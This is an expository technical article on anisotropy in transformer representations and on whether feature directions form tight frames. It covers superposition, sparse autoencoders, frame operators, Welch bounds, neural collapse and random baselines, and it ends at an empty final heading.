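# Anisotropy in transformer representations and tight-frame accounts of feature geometry

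## Hidden states, features and tight frames

Anisotropy is the uneven spread of a set of vectors over the directions of the space that contains them. In research on language models, the word usually refers to the observation that the vectors a model computes while processing text point in broadly similar directions. A tight frame, a concept from linear algebra and signal processing, is close to the opposite, a set of vectors that covers every direction of the space equally. In some theories of how language models store information, the directions that represent individual properties of a text form a tight frame. The observed anisotropy appears at first to contradict these theories.

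### The vectors inside a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of d numbers, called its token embedding. The model looks up the embeddings for the tokens in the text and passes them through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. Its length d is the same at every layer; in Pythia-70M, a small model that researchers often study, d is 512.

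Each layer has two parts, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. The attention part gathers information from the current and earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms the hidden state of one token on its own. The model adds both results to the vector it already had. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as

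h(new) = h(old) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward)

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. This matters for anisotropy because if an early layer adds the same vector to every token's hidden state, that vector stays until a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the model uses the output matrix (many papers call it the unembedding matrix) to turn a hidden state into a prediction. This matrix holds one vector per vocabulary token. The model normalises the last hidden state and takes its inner product with each of these vectors. The results are the scores of the possible next tokens, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

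Normalisation layers keep the size of the numbers under control, and most models apply one before each attention and feed-forward part. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts from a vector the average of its own d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Ferrando and colleagues describe the first two steps geometrically, with the subtraction projecting the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1) and the division placing it on a sphere of radius √d. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. LayerNorm averages over the coordinates of a single hidden state, not over many tokens, so it does not in general remove a component that all hidden states share.

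### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that the model represents, for instance that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden states. The model expresses a feature by adding a multiple of that direction, so a hidden state is a weighted sum:

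h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Wf

Here w₁ to wₙ are the feature directions, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero when the feature is absent. The dictionary is the d by n matrix W whose columns are the feature directions.

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a model with d = 512 could represent only 512 features, which seems far too few for everything a text can be about. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions (n > d), with some feature directions overlapping. This overlap causes interference, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. Elhage and colleagues give two reasons why superposition can still be worthwhile. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and most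 features are absent from most inputs, so they seldom interfere.

"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated the effect on very small networks that had to compress five synthetic features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90% sparsity it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

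Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Take three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use w₁, w₂ and w₃ to represent red, green and blue. A colour with amounts r, g and b becomes the point rw₁ + gw₂ + bw₃. This point has only two coordinates, so some colours share a point. For example, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0). If colours can mix at most two of the three primaries, each point represents a single colour.

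Suppose that only red is present, with strength t. The inner products of the hidden state with the three feature directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The standard ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves t for red and zero for the others. If red and green are both present at strength t, the same procedure identifies the right pair but gives each a strength of only t/2. It fails when all three features are equally strong, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, because the three vectors then add up to zero and the hidden state is the same as if no feature were present.

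In a toy network one can look up the feature directions. In a real language model nobody knows them in advance, and the usual way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few dictionary vectors. The version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained takes a hidden state x and computes n coefficients, c = ReLU(Wᵀx + b). It then rebuilds the hidden state as x̂ = Wc. Training minimises

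‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by the constant α, pushes most of the coefficients to zero. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1, because the network could otherwise lower the second term without changing the reconstruction, by making the vectors longer and the coefficients smaller.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest dictionary has about 34 million vectors, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token. Their reconstruction also has an extra term:

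x̂ = b + f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ

Because the vector b is the same for every token, it can absorb any component that all hidden states share, and the dictionary need not contain that component. The SAE of Cunningham and colleagues has no such term in its reconstruction, so the shared component has to come from the dictionary vectors. Two SAEs trained on the same hidden states could therefore learn dictionaries with different geometry for a reason that has little to do with the language model.

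There are other reasons to treat an SAE dictionary as an estimate. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues may leave up to 35% of the variance of the hidden states unexplained, and about 65% of the vectors in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

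### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The cosine similarity of two vectors compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the three-colour example every vector has length 1, so the cosine equals the inner product. For red and green it is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2. For green and blue it is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, and for red and blue it is also −1/2.

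A set of vectors is isotropic if it favours no direction, and anisotropic otherwise. This can be made precise in more than one way. A common measure is the mean cosine, the average cosine similarity over pairs of vectors. It is close to 0 for a large set of random directions and close to 1 for vectors in a narrow cone. Closing the three colour vectors like a fan until neighbours are 10 degrees apart raises their mean cosine from −0.5 to 0.97.

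The other common definition uses the covariance matrix, which describes how a set of vectors spreads around its average. The set is isotropic if this matrix is a multiple of the identity, σ²I. Shi and colleagues use the word in this sense for feature strengths. The two definitions can give very different results, so a report of anisotropy means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. For example, a round cloud of points centred far from the origin has an isotropic covariance matrix, but all its points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so the mean cosine is close to 1.

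### Frames, tight frames and the Welch floor

Frame theory studies sets of vectors that have more members than the space has dimensions. According to the definition in *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (2011), vectors w₁ to wₙ form a frame if there are two positive numbers A and B such that, for every vector x,

A‖x‖² ≤ (x·w₁)² + … + (x·wₙ)² ≤ B‖x‖²

For a unit vector x, the sum in the middle measures how strongly the set covers the direction of x. The lower bound guarantees that the set covers every direction at least partly. This is a weak condition in finite dimensions, where any spanning set satisfies it.

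The frame operator collects the coverage of all directions in a single d by d matrix:

F = WWᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₙwₙᵀ

The sum in the definition equals xᵀFx. The best possible values of A and B are therefore the smallest and the largest eigenvalue of F. For the three colour vectors the matrix is easy to work out by hand. The top left entry is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, the bottom right entry is 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2, and the two off-diagonal entries are 0 − √3/4 + √3/4 = 0. So

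F = (3/2) I

and every direction in the plane gets the same coverage, 3/2. The closed-up fan is still a frame, but its eigenvalues are about 2.94 and 0.06: it covers the direction along its middle almost fifty times as strongly as the direction across.

A tight frame is a frame with A = B, or equivalently one whose frame operator is a multiple of the identity, F = A·I. If all the vectors have length 1, it is a unit-norm tight frame. The diagonal entries of F add up to the sum of the squared lengths, which is then n. Since all d of these entries equal A, A = n/d, which is 3/2 for three vectors in the plane. As with perpendicular axes, one can rebuild any x from its inner products with the vectors, using x = (1/A)[(x·w₁)w₁ + … + (x·wₙ)wₙ].

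Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recently introduced the frame operator, F, to the study of language models in *Spectral Superposition*, as a tool for describing feature geometry. They use the same triangle to represent rock, paper and scissors, and prove that under certain conditions the features of toy models form tight frames. Part of F's appeal is that it does not depend on the order in which the features are listed. The Gram matrix WᵀW, the table of all pairwise inner products, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as F, but reordering the features rearranges its entries.

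Those shared eigenvalues link tightness to cosines. For n unit vectors, the eigenvalues of F add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of the Gram matrix. That second sum is smallest when all d eigenvalues are equal, which is exactly when the frame is tight, and it then comes to n²/d. Take away the n diagonal entries, which are all 1, and divide by the n(n − 1) entries that remain. The result is the smallest possible mean squared cosine between n unit vectors in d dimensions, the Welch floor:

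(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

For three vectors in the plane, the floor is 1/4, and the colour vectors reach it exactly because their cosines are all −1/2. For 1,024 vectors in 512 dimensions, the floor is 1/1023, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about ±0.03.

A stricter criterion looks only at the worst pair. The coherence of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them:

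μ = max |wᵢ·wⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j

A maximum cannot be smaller than an average, so μ is at least the square root of the Welch floor. This inequality is called the Welch bound, and equality requires all pairs to have the same absolute cosine. A unit-norm tight frame with this property is an equiangular tight frame (ETF), in which |wᵢ·wⱼ| = √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) for every pair. The colour vectors form an ETF. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found is a tight frame but is not equiangular, because neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.31 and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. Its mean squared cosine equals the floor of 0.375, but its coherence of 0.81 is well above the Welch bound of 0.61.

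ETFs are much rarer than tight frames. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (Datta and Oldroyd, 2018) notes that an ETF in d-dimensional real space can have at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors. Even below that limit, no ETF exists for many pairs of n and d. In the plane the limit is three, so the triangle is the largest ETF, but regular polygons give a tight frame for every n from three upwards. A theory that requires only a tight frame is therefore much less restrictive than one that requires an ETF.

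Researchers report that hidden states and token embeddings lie in a narrow cone, whereas a tight frame favours no direction. This finding refutes a tight-frame account of features only if both concern the same vectors.

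## Stating which vectors are said to form a tight frame

Researchers have made claims of widely varying strength about tight frames in neural networks. The strongest is that all of a model's feature directions form a single tight frame. Weaker claims are that the directions divide into many small tight frames, or that together they form a roughly tight frame. Another claim, about networks that classify inputs, does not concern feature directions.

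### One tight frame for the whole dictionary

The argument for a single tight frame is based on interference. Suppose a model reads the strength of feature i by taking the inner product of the hidden state with wᵢ. Shi and colleagues call this a tied readout, because the same vectors write the features into the hidden state and read them out. The n readings are the entries of Wᵀh = WᵀWf, so the error is (WᵀW − I)f.

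Assume also that every feature direction has length 1, and that the feature strengths are uncorrelated, average to zero and all have the same variance σ². The diagonal of WᵀW − I is then zero, and the expected squared error is

σ² × (the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j)

The sum in brackets is the total squared interference. Its minimum is the Welch floor times the n(n − 1) terms of the sum, which comes to n(n − d)/d, and only a tight frame reaches it. If the eigenvalues of the frame operator F are n/d + δₖ instead of n/d, the argument behind the floor gives

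total interference = n(n − d)/d + (the sum of all δₖ²)

Any departure from tightness therefore adds to the interference. The total is 1.5 for the three colour vectors, and it rises to about 5.6 if they are rearranged with 10 degrees between neighbours. Shi and colleagues trace the bound to work in frame theory by Welch (1974) and by Benedetto and Fickus (2003).

The assumption of a zero average is harmless, because the model can add a constant to each reading. But if the variances are unequal or the correlations are not zero, the error gives some overlaps more weight than others, and a tight frame may no longer be the best arrangement.

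The tied readout is also a real restriction, because a transformer learns the weights that read from the hidden state separately from those that write to it and need not read feature i with wᵢ. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout can bring the error below σ²(n − d), and that the best readout reaches this value for every dictionary that spans the space. For three vectors in the plane, the value is σ², whether they form a triangle or a narrow fan. If the reading vectors can be chosen freely and there is no noise, the argument gives no reason to expect a model to spread its features out.

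A tight frame is again preferable when the hidden state is noisy. To separate the features of the fan, the readout has to magnify the direction that the fan barely covers, along with any noise in that direction. If each coordinate of the hidden state carries independent noise of variance τ², the noise adds τ² times the sum of 1/λₖ to the error of this readout, where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of F. This is about 1.3τ² for the triangle and 17τ² for the fan. Since the eigenvalues must add up to n, the sum is smallest when they are all equal, which makes the frame tight.

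All of this concerns the best possible arrangement for reading features linearly. It does not show that training produces this arrangement, and even the toy networks do not always learn it.

### Separate tight frames on perpendicular subspaces

The pentagon was the result of squeezing five features into two dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks more features and more dimensions, they did not get one large, even arrangement. The features formed small groups, each with its own subspace perpendicular to the others. To describe the groups, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

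Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / (the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all j, including i)

A feature perpendicular to all others has Dᵢ = 1. Two opposite vectors share one dimension and get 1/2 each, an arrangement the networks tended to learn over a wide range of sparsity levels. Other features clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which look like a cube with one face twisted). When five features shared three dimensions, three got 2/3 and two got 1/2, rather than 3/5 each, because they formed a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair along the axis perpendicular to it.

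This last arrangement is not a tight frame, because its frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the axis of the pair. Its total interference is 3.5, above the minimum of 3.33 for five unit vectors in three dimensions. But the toy networks pass their outputs through a ReLU, so they do not minimise linear interference. Elhage and colleagues suggest that having many features interfere at once could be especially harmful for such a network. Separate groups avoid this because features in perpendicular subspaces do not interfere.

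Ivanov and colleagues use the same five vectors, labelled rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, to introduce a general theorem. They first rewrite the fraction as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)

For a unit vector, this is 1 divided by the coverage that the whole dictionary gives to its direction. They then compare Dᵢ with a second quantity, the leverage ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. (If the dictionary does not span the whole space, the argument works within its span.) The leverages always add up to d, because their sum is the trace of F⁻¹F, the identity matrix. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

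‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ)

and dividing by wᵢᵀFwᵢ turns this into Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ. The fractions Dᵢ therefore add up to at most d. Ivanov and colleagues speak of capacity saturation when the sum equals d, so that the features use up all the available dimensions. The triangle is saturated, with 3 × 2/3 = 2. The fractions of the fan add up to only 1.04, so almost half of the plane goes to waste.

In a saturated dictionary, every Dᵢ equals its ℓᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore holds with equality for every feature, which happens only if Fwᵢ = λwᵢ for some number λ. Every feature direction is thus an eigenvector of F, a property that Ivanov and colleagues call spectral localisation.

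From here it is a short step to tight frames. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular if their eigenvalues differ, so sorting the features by eigenvalue produces groups in perpendicular subspaces. Within the subspace of one group, the other features contribute nothing to F. The vectors of the group alone must therefore satisfy

the sum of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the group = λI

on that subspace, which is the definition of a tight frame. This is their Theorem 3. Two triangles in perpendicular planes have the same eigenvalue and count as one group, and if all groups have the same eigenvalue, the whole dictionary is a tight frame.

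The theorem applies only to saturated dictionaries, so Ivanov and colleagues checked whether training produces them. They trained 3,200 toy networks, each with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 hidden dimensions, and a sparsity from 0 to 0.99. In every run, the fractions added up to approximately the number of dimensions.

For the narrowest networks, this is weak evidence, because a large random set of vectors covers a small space quite evenly. In 16 dimensions, 1,024 random unit vectors would reach about 98.5% of the maximum. The same number in 512 dimensions would reach only about two thirds, so near-saturation there is much stronger evidence of an effect of training.

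The fit was slightly worse at high sparsity, where some features spread over several eigenspaces. This could matter for language models, whose features seem to be far sparser than any in these runs. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the sparsity is above 99.999%.

The theorem still holds approximately when the sum of the fractions falls slightly short of its maximum. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the sum is 99% of the maximum, the features whose Dᵢ is at least 10% below ℓᵢ account for no more than a tenth of the total leverage. However, the sum is not very sensitive to uneven coverage. A feature direction that mixes eigenvectors with eigenvalues between 1 and 3 loses at most 25% of its leverage, so a dictionary can come fairly close to saturation while its coverage varies by a factor of three.

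The paper says that it verified saturation only in toy models. It suggests that these results are so clean mainly because the network's tied readout makes the loss depend on W only through the Gram matrix. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) proved the same result earlier in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They call Dᵢ the capacity of a feature and show that a dictionary is saturated exactly when it splits into tight frames on perpendicular subspaces. But in their toy model, which has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, all the features that share dimensions form one large tight frame instead of small groups. The size of the groups therefore depends on the network's task.

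The vectors in this large frame do not all have length 1. Less important features have shorter vectors, which lie closer together and so keep the coverage even. Rescaling all the vectors to length 1, as some SAEs do with their dictionaries, would generally stop the frame from being tight. Scherlis and colleagues warn that "balanced" coverage does not mean that the vectors are centred on the origin. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a tight frame for the plane, but their average is (1/2, 1/2).

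A split into tight frames is a very weak condition unless more is known about the groups. For example, a dictionary in 512 dimensions could have 513 identical unit vectors on the first axis and one on each of the other 511 axes. This dictionary is saturated and each of its groups is a tight frame, but it covers the first axis 513 times as strongly as any other, and its mean cosine is 0.25. The theorem allows this arrangement, although the loss function rules out storing 513 features in the same place. Coverage is much more even in the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found. For unit vectors, the eigenvalue of a group is 1/Dᵢ, which ranges from 1 for a feature with its own dimension to 8/3 for a square antiprism.

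### Class means after subtracting the global mean

Neural collapse occurs in classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of c classes. Late in training, the last hidden states of all the inputs in a class draw close to their average, the class mean. The standard definition subtracts the global mean, the average of the class means, from each class mean. The resulting c vectors form a simplex ETF, meaning that they have equal length and every pair has a cosine of −1/(c − 1). The classifier vectors, whose inner products with the hidden state give the class scores, point in the same directions as these centered means.

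Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a simplified model in which this arrangement is optimal. With three classes, the colour vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the classifier vectors, and every input of class i has the hidden state (2/3)wᵢ. This state's inner products with the classifier vectors are 2/3 for the correct class and −1/3 for the other two. Adding 1/3 to each gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, so the squared error is zero.

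Subtracting the global mean can greatly change the cosines between vectors. If each of the three colour vectors is given a third coordinate of 10, the new vectors lie in a narrow cone, with cosines of about 0.985. Their average is (0, 0, 10), and subtracting it brings back the triangle, with cosines of −0.5. The same class means can therefore be highly anisotropic before centring and form an ETF afterwards, so a high mean cosine between raw hidden states is not evidence against neural collapse.

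Even after centring, the simplex may be a tight frame only for its span, because its c vectors add up to zero and so span only c − 1 dimensions. In a classifier with 10 classes and 512 hidden dimensions, unit-length vectors give a frame operator with eigenvalue 10/9 in nine directions and zero in the other 503. Because some eigenvalues are zero, the vectors are not a frame for the whole space.

The definition also doesn't transfer directly to language models. If every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 counted as a class, the simplex would need 49,999 dimensions, but Pythia-70M has only 512. Ivanitskiy and colleagues rightly regard neural collapse as distinct from superposition. Each input belongs to a single class, so the hidden state never has to hold several class vectors at once. The closest counterparts of classifier vectors in a language model are the vectors of the output matrix, whose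 arrangement can be determined only by measurement.

### Dictionaries that are only nearly tight

A dictionary may not need to be exactly tight to work well. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a model in which each feature is either present or absent. The hidden state h is the sum of the directions of the present features, and the readout classifies feature i as present if wᵢ·h + bᵢ is positive. They ask when the readout identifies exactly the present features.

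In their first result, each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. For unit vectors, they set the constant to

bᵢ = −1/2 − p × (the sum of wᵢ·wⱼ over all j ≠ i)

Without interference, the inner product wᵢ·h would be 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and the −1/2 puts the threshold halfway between the two. The second term cancels the average interference. If the feature directions add up to zero, bᵢ is the same for all features, but the proof does not require this. What remains is random variation around the average, with a variance of at most p times λmax, the largest eigenvalue of F. A standard probability bound (Bernstein's inequality) then shows that the procedure gets all n features right with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that

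p ≤ (1/λmax) × (1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6)

where μ is the coherence of the dictionary.

For a tight frame, λmax equals n/d. If the coherence is also well below 1/log n, recovery is guaranteed for an expected number of active features, pn, up to the order of d/log n. If the tightness ratio is 2, λmax doubles and this guaranteed number halves. A moderate departure from tightness therefore reduces the model's capacity for simultaneous features somewhat, but does not make recovery fail suddenly.

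With n = 1,024, d = 512 and a 1% chance of error, the guarantee covers only about 2.6 active features on average, even for a tight frame with the lowest possible coherence, 0.031. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real dictionaries may do much better.

In a second group of results, the procedure must work for every set of up to k active features. For an ETF with more than d + 1 vectors, Ivanitskiy and colleagues find that the largest such k is 1/μ rounded up to a whole number, then halved and rounded down. In an ETF of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, all cosines are ±1/7, so the limit is three. Some larger sets still work, and the paper illustrates one with six active features. In general, the limit for ETFs grows with √d. For dictionaries of random Gaussian vectors, it is at least of the order of √(d/log n), which is not much lower. Random dictionaries can thus come close to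 the ETF limit without being tight, so a model's ability to recover its features does not show that they form a tight frame.

Some evidence suggests that networks learn dictionaries of this looser kind. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite an analysis of toy networks with separate writing and reading matrices, in which the product of the two has equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries that average to zero. They also mention a report of ETF-like structure in GPT-2's weight matrices, but weight matrices are not the same as feature dictionaries.

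| Claim | Vectors | Centred? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dictionary is a unit-norm tight frame | Feature directions | Not necessarily | Proof that it minimises interference for equally strong, uncorrelated features with a tied linear readout; some small toy networks, such as the pentagon |
| The dictionary splits into tight frames on perpendicular subspaces | Feature directions | Not necessarily | Proof for saturated dictionaries; approximate saturation in 3,200 toy networks |
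| Neural collapse: a simplex ETF, possibly tight only within its span | Class means and classifier vectors | Yes, the definition subtracts the global mean | Classifiers late in training |
| The dictionary is nearly tight and has low coherence | Feature directions | Not necessarily | Proof that this suffices to recover a limited number of on/off features; toy networks with a similar structure |

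## Working out what a tight frame rules out

The vectors of a tight frame can have a nonzero mean, but in hundreds of dimensions that mean must be small. A mean cosine of 0.01 between pairs of vectors is enough to rule out a tight frame. This limit applies only to the vectors claimed to form the frame. Hidden states are mixtures of feature directions, so they can lie in a narrow cone even when the feature directions do not.

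The numerical example uses d = 768, the length of the hidden states in the smallest GPT-2 model, and n = 24,576 feature directions, or 32 per dimension.

### The largest mean cosine a tight frame can have

Let w₁ to wₙ be unit vectors and let s be their sum. Multiplying out s·s gives the inner product of every vector with every vector, including itself. Heineken, Morillas and Tarazaga (2019), in *Balanced frames*, use this identity to characterise frames whose vectors add up to zero, which they call balanced. It also gives the mean cosine with self-pairs included:

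c = ‖s‖² / n²

Now let u be the unit vector that points along s. The set covers this direction with strength

uᵀFu = (w₁·u)² + … + (wₙ·u)²

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Here the average of wᵢ·u is ‖s‖/n, so the coverage of u is at least n(‖s‖/n)² = nc. No direction gets more coverage than λmax, the largest eigenvalue of F, and therefore λmax ≥ nc. Dividing both sides by n/d gives

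tightness ratio ≥ dc

In a tight frame the ratio is 1, so c is at most 1/d. Researchers usually average over pairs of different vectors instead. Taking out the n self-pairs, each with a cosine of 1, changes the mean to (nc − 1)/(n − 1), and the limit becomes

mean cosine over distinct pairs ≤ (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

This upper limit on the mean cosine equals the Welch floor. For 24,576 vectors in 768 dimensions, it is 31/24,575, or about 0.0013.

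If the mean cosine between feature directions in this space is 0.1, the tightness ratio is at least 76.8, so some direction gets at least about 77 times its even share of coverage. (Self-pairs add only about 0.00004 to the mean.) A mean cosine of 0.01 still forces a ratio of at least 7.7. Even approximate tightness limits the mean cosine, which can be at most 0.0026 when the tightness ratio is 2. If the dictionary splits into tight frames on perpendicular subspaces, a mean cosine of 0.1 requires one of those frames to have an eigenvalue of at least 2,458, while the average eigenvalue is 32.

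A tight frame reaches the limit when all its vectors make the same angle with u, with a cosine of 1/√d. In 768 dimensions this is 0.036, an angle of 87.9 degrees. All the vectors of a tight frame can therefore lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, as long as most of them stay close to it. Any tight frame can be arranged this way by reversing every vector on the far side of the hyperplane. The frame stays tight because reversing a vector does not change F, as Okoudjou (2015) points out in *Preconditioning techniques in frame theory and probabilistic frames*. For a large set of evenly scattered directions, these reversals raise the mean cosine from about 0 to about 0.0008, which is still below the limit.

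Reversing vectors also shows why a low mean cosine is not evidence *for* a tight frame. If half the vectors are copies of v and the other half are copies of −v, they add up to zero, so c = 0. But they all lie along a single line, and their tightness ratio is 768, the largest possible. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), citing earlier work by Rudman and colleagues, makes the same objection to using the mean cosine to measure isotropy, since it is 0 for any data that average to zero, whatever their shape.

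*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) provides a milder case, from a toy network trained to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. The features formed ten opposite pairs, which is a tight frame. When the researchers added an attention head that had to respond to two particular features, those two became perpendicular to all the others. If the other 18 features have unit length and share the remaining 8 dimensions evenly, the eigenvalues of F are 1 and 2.25, and the tightness ratio is 1.125, a departure from tightness that the mean cosine would not reveal.

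### Vectors of unequal length

The limit on the mean cosine assumes unit vectors. A tight frame whose vectors differ in length can far exceed it, because the frame operator depends on length, which the cosine ignores. For example, suppose a frame has 100 copies of (0.1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1). The short vectors contribute 100 × 0.01 = 1 along the first axis and the long one contributes 1 along the second, so F = I and the frame is tight, but the mean cosine is 0.98.

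In the toy networks of Scherlis and colleagues, less important features have shorter vectors and lie closer together, so a high mean cosine would not be enough to refute a tight frame. Testing for one requires computing F from the vectors at their actual lengths.

A stricter kind of crowding does rule out every choice of lengths. In a tight frame with frame operator A·I, the coverage of any unit vector u satisfies

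‖w₁‖² cos²θ₁ + … + ‖wₙ‖² cos²θₙ = A = (‖w₁‖² + … + ‖wₙ‖²) / d

where θᵢ is the angle between wᵢ and u. So the average of cos²θᵢ, weighted by squared length, is exactly 1/d. That is impossible if every single cosine is larger than 1/√d. Okoudjou gives this as a condition under which no rescaling of the vectors can produce a tight frame. In 768 dimensions the cone does not have to be narrow at all: if every vector lies within 87.9 degrees of one axis, a tight frame is out of the question. But the condition must hold for all the vectors, and in the example with 101 vectors a single exception was enough to rescue the frame.

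### Random directions are already nearly tight

Suppose a researcher finds that a dictionary has a tightness ratio of 1.4. Choosing the directions at random would give the same ratio, so the finding is not strong support for a tight-frame theory.

For independent random unit vectors, the expected squared cosine of a pair is 1/d. The squared eigenvalues of F add up to the sum of all squared entries of the Gram matrix, which is then n + n(n − 1)/d on average. Comparing this with d equal eigenvalues of n/d shows how much the eigenvalues vary:

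variance of the eigenvalues / (n/d)² ≈ (d − 1)/n

At 32 vectors per dimension this is about 1/32, so the standard deviation of the eigenvalues is about 18% of their average. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on the eigenvalues of large random matrices, also gives the two ends of their range:

(n/d)(1 − √(d/n))² and (n/d)(1 + √(d/n))²

These are 0.68 and 1.38 times the average. A random dictionary of this shape therefore has a tightness ratio of about 1.4.

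A tightness ratio is hard to interpret without n and d, because the random baseline depends on the number of vectors per dimension. With two vectors per dimension, random directions have a ratio of about 2.9, so a measured ratio of 1.4 would suggest that training had spread the features out. With 85 per dimension, the random ratio is about 1.2, so 1.4 would be slightly worse than chance.

Random directions look even better by the mean squared cosine, which for them is 1/d. That is (n − 1)/(n − d) times the Welch floor, or 3.2% above it for the shape used here. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, warn against treating closeness to this floor as a sign of efficient learning. They generated seven random dictionaries with 4.5 to 85.3 vectors per dimension and found that the interference remaining under the best linear readout was 1.0000 to 1.0005 times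 the floor.

The mean squared cosine is also poor at detecting a single crowded direction. If one direction had ten times the average coverage and the others shared the rest evenly, the mean squared cosine would be only 11% above the floor, while the tightness ratio would be 10. The largest eigenvalue is therefore more informative for testing a theory that requires equal coverage of every direction.

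### Hidden states are not the dictionary

Researchers report that the hidden states h = Wf lie in a narrow cone. The arrangement of these vectors depends on both the dictionary W and the feature strengths f, which change from token to token. No tight-frame theory includes the claim that the hidden states form a tight frame.

To separate the two influences, let mᵢ be the average strength of feature i and σᵢ² its variance. The hidden states have the average

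m₁w₁ + … + mₙwₙ

and a single hidden state differs from it by the sum of the terms (fᵢ − mᵢ)wᵢ. If the strengths are independent, the cross terms vanish on average, and the covariance matrix of the hidden states is

σ₁²w₁w₁ᵀ + … + σₙ²wₙwₙᵀ = WDWᵀ

where D is the diagonal matrix of the variances. (It has nothing to do with the fractions Dᵢ from the toy models.) The frame operator is WWᵀ, the same sum without the variances. The two matrices have the same shape if all the variances are equal. This is the case in the toy network of Franco and colleagues, where every feature is active with the same probability and has a strength between 0 and 1 when it is. It is hard to see why it would hold in a language model, in which one feature may stand for English text and another for a rare surname.

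The three colour vectors have F = (3/2)I, so the dictionary covers all directions equally, but unequal feature variances can still give the hidden states more variance in some directions than in others. Suppose red has variance 4, and green and blue each have variance 1. The top left entry of the covariance matrix is 4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 4.5, the bottom right entry is 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5, and the off-diagonal entries still cancel. The hidden states therefore have three times as much variance along the red direction as perpendicular to it.

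With a unit-norm tight frame and independent feature strengths, the variance of the hidden states in any direction lies between n/d times the smallest feature variance σᵢ² and n/d times the largest. So if the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix differ by a factor of 1,000, the dictionary can be tight only if the feature variances differ by at least that factor. They can easily differ this much when some features are active on half of all tokens and others on one in a million.

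### One feature that is always on

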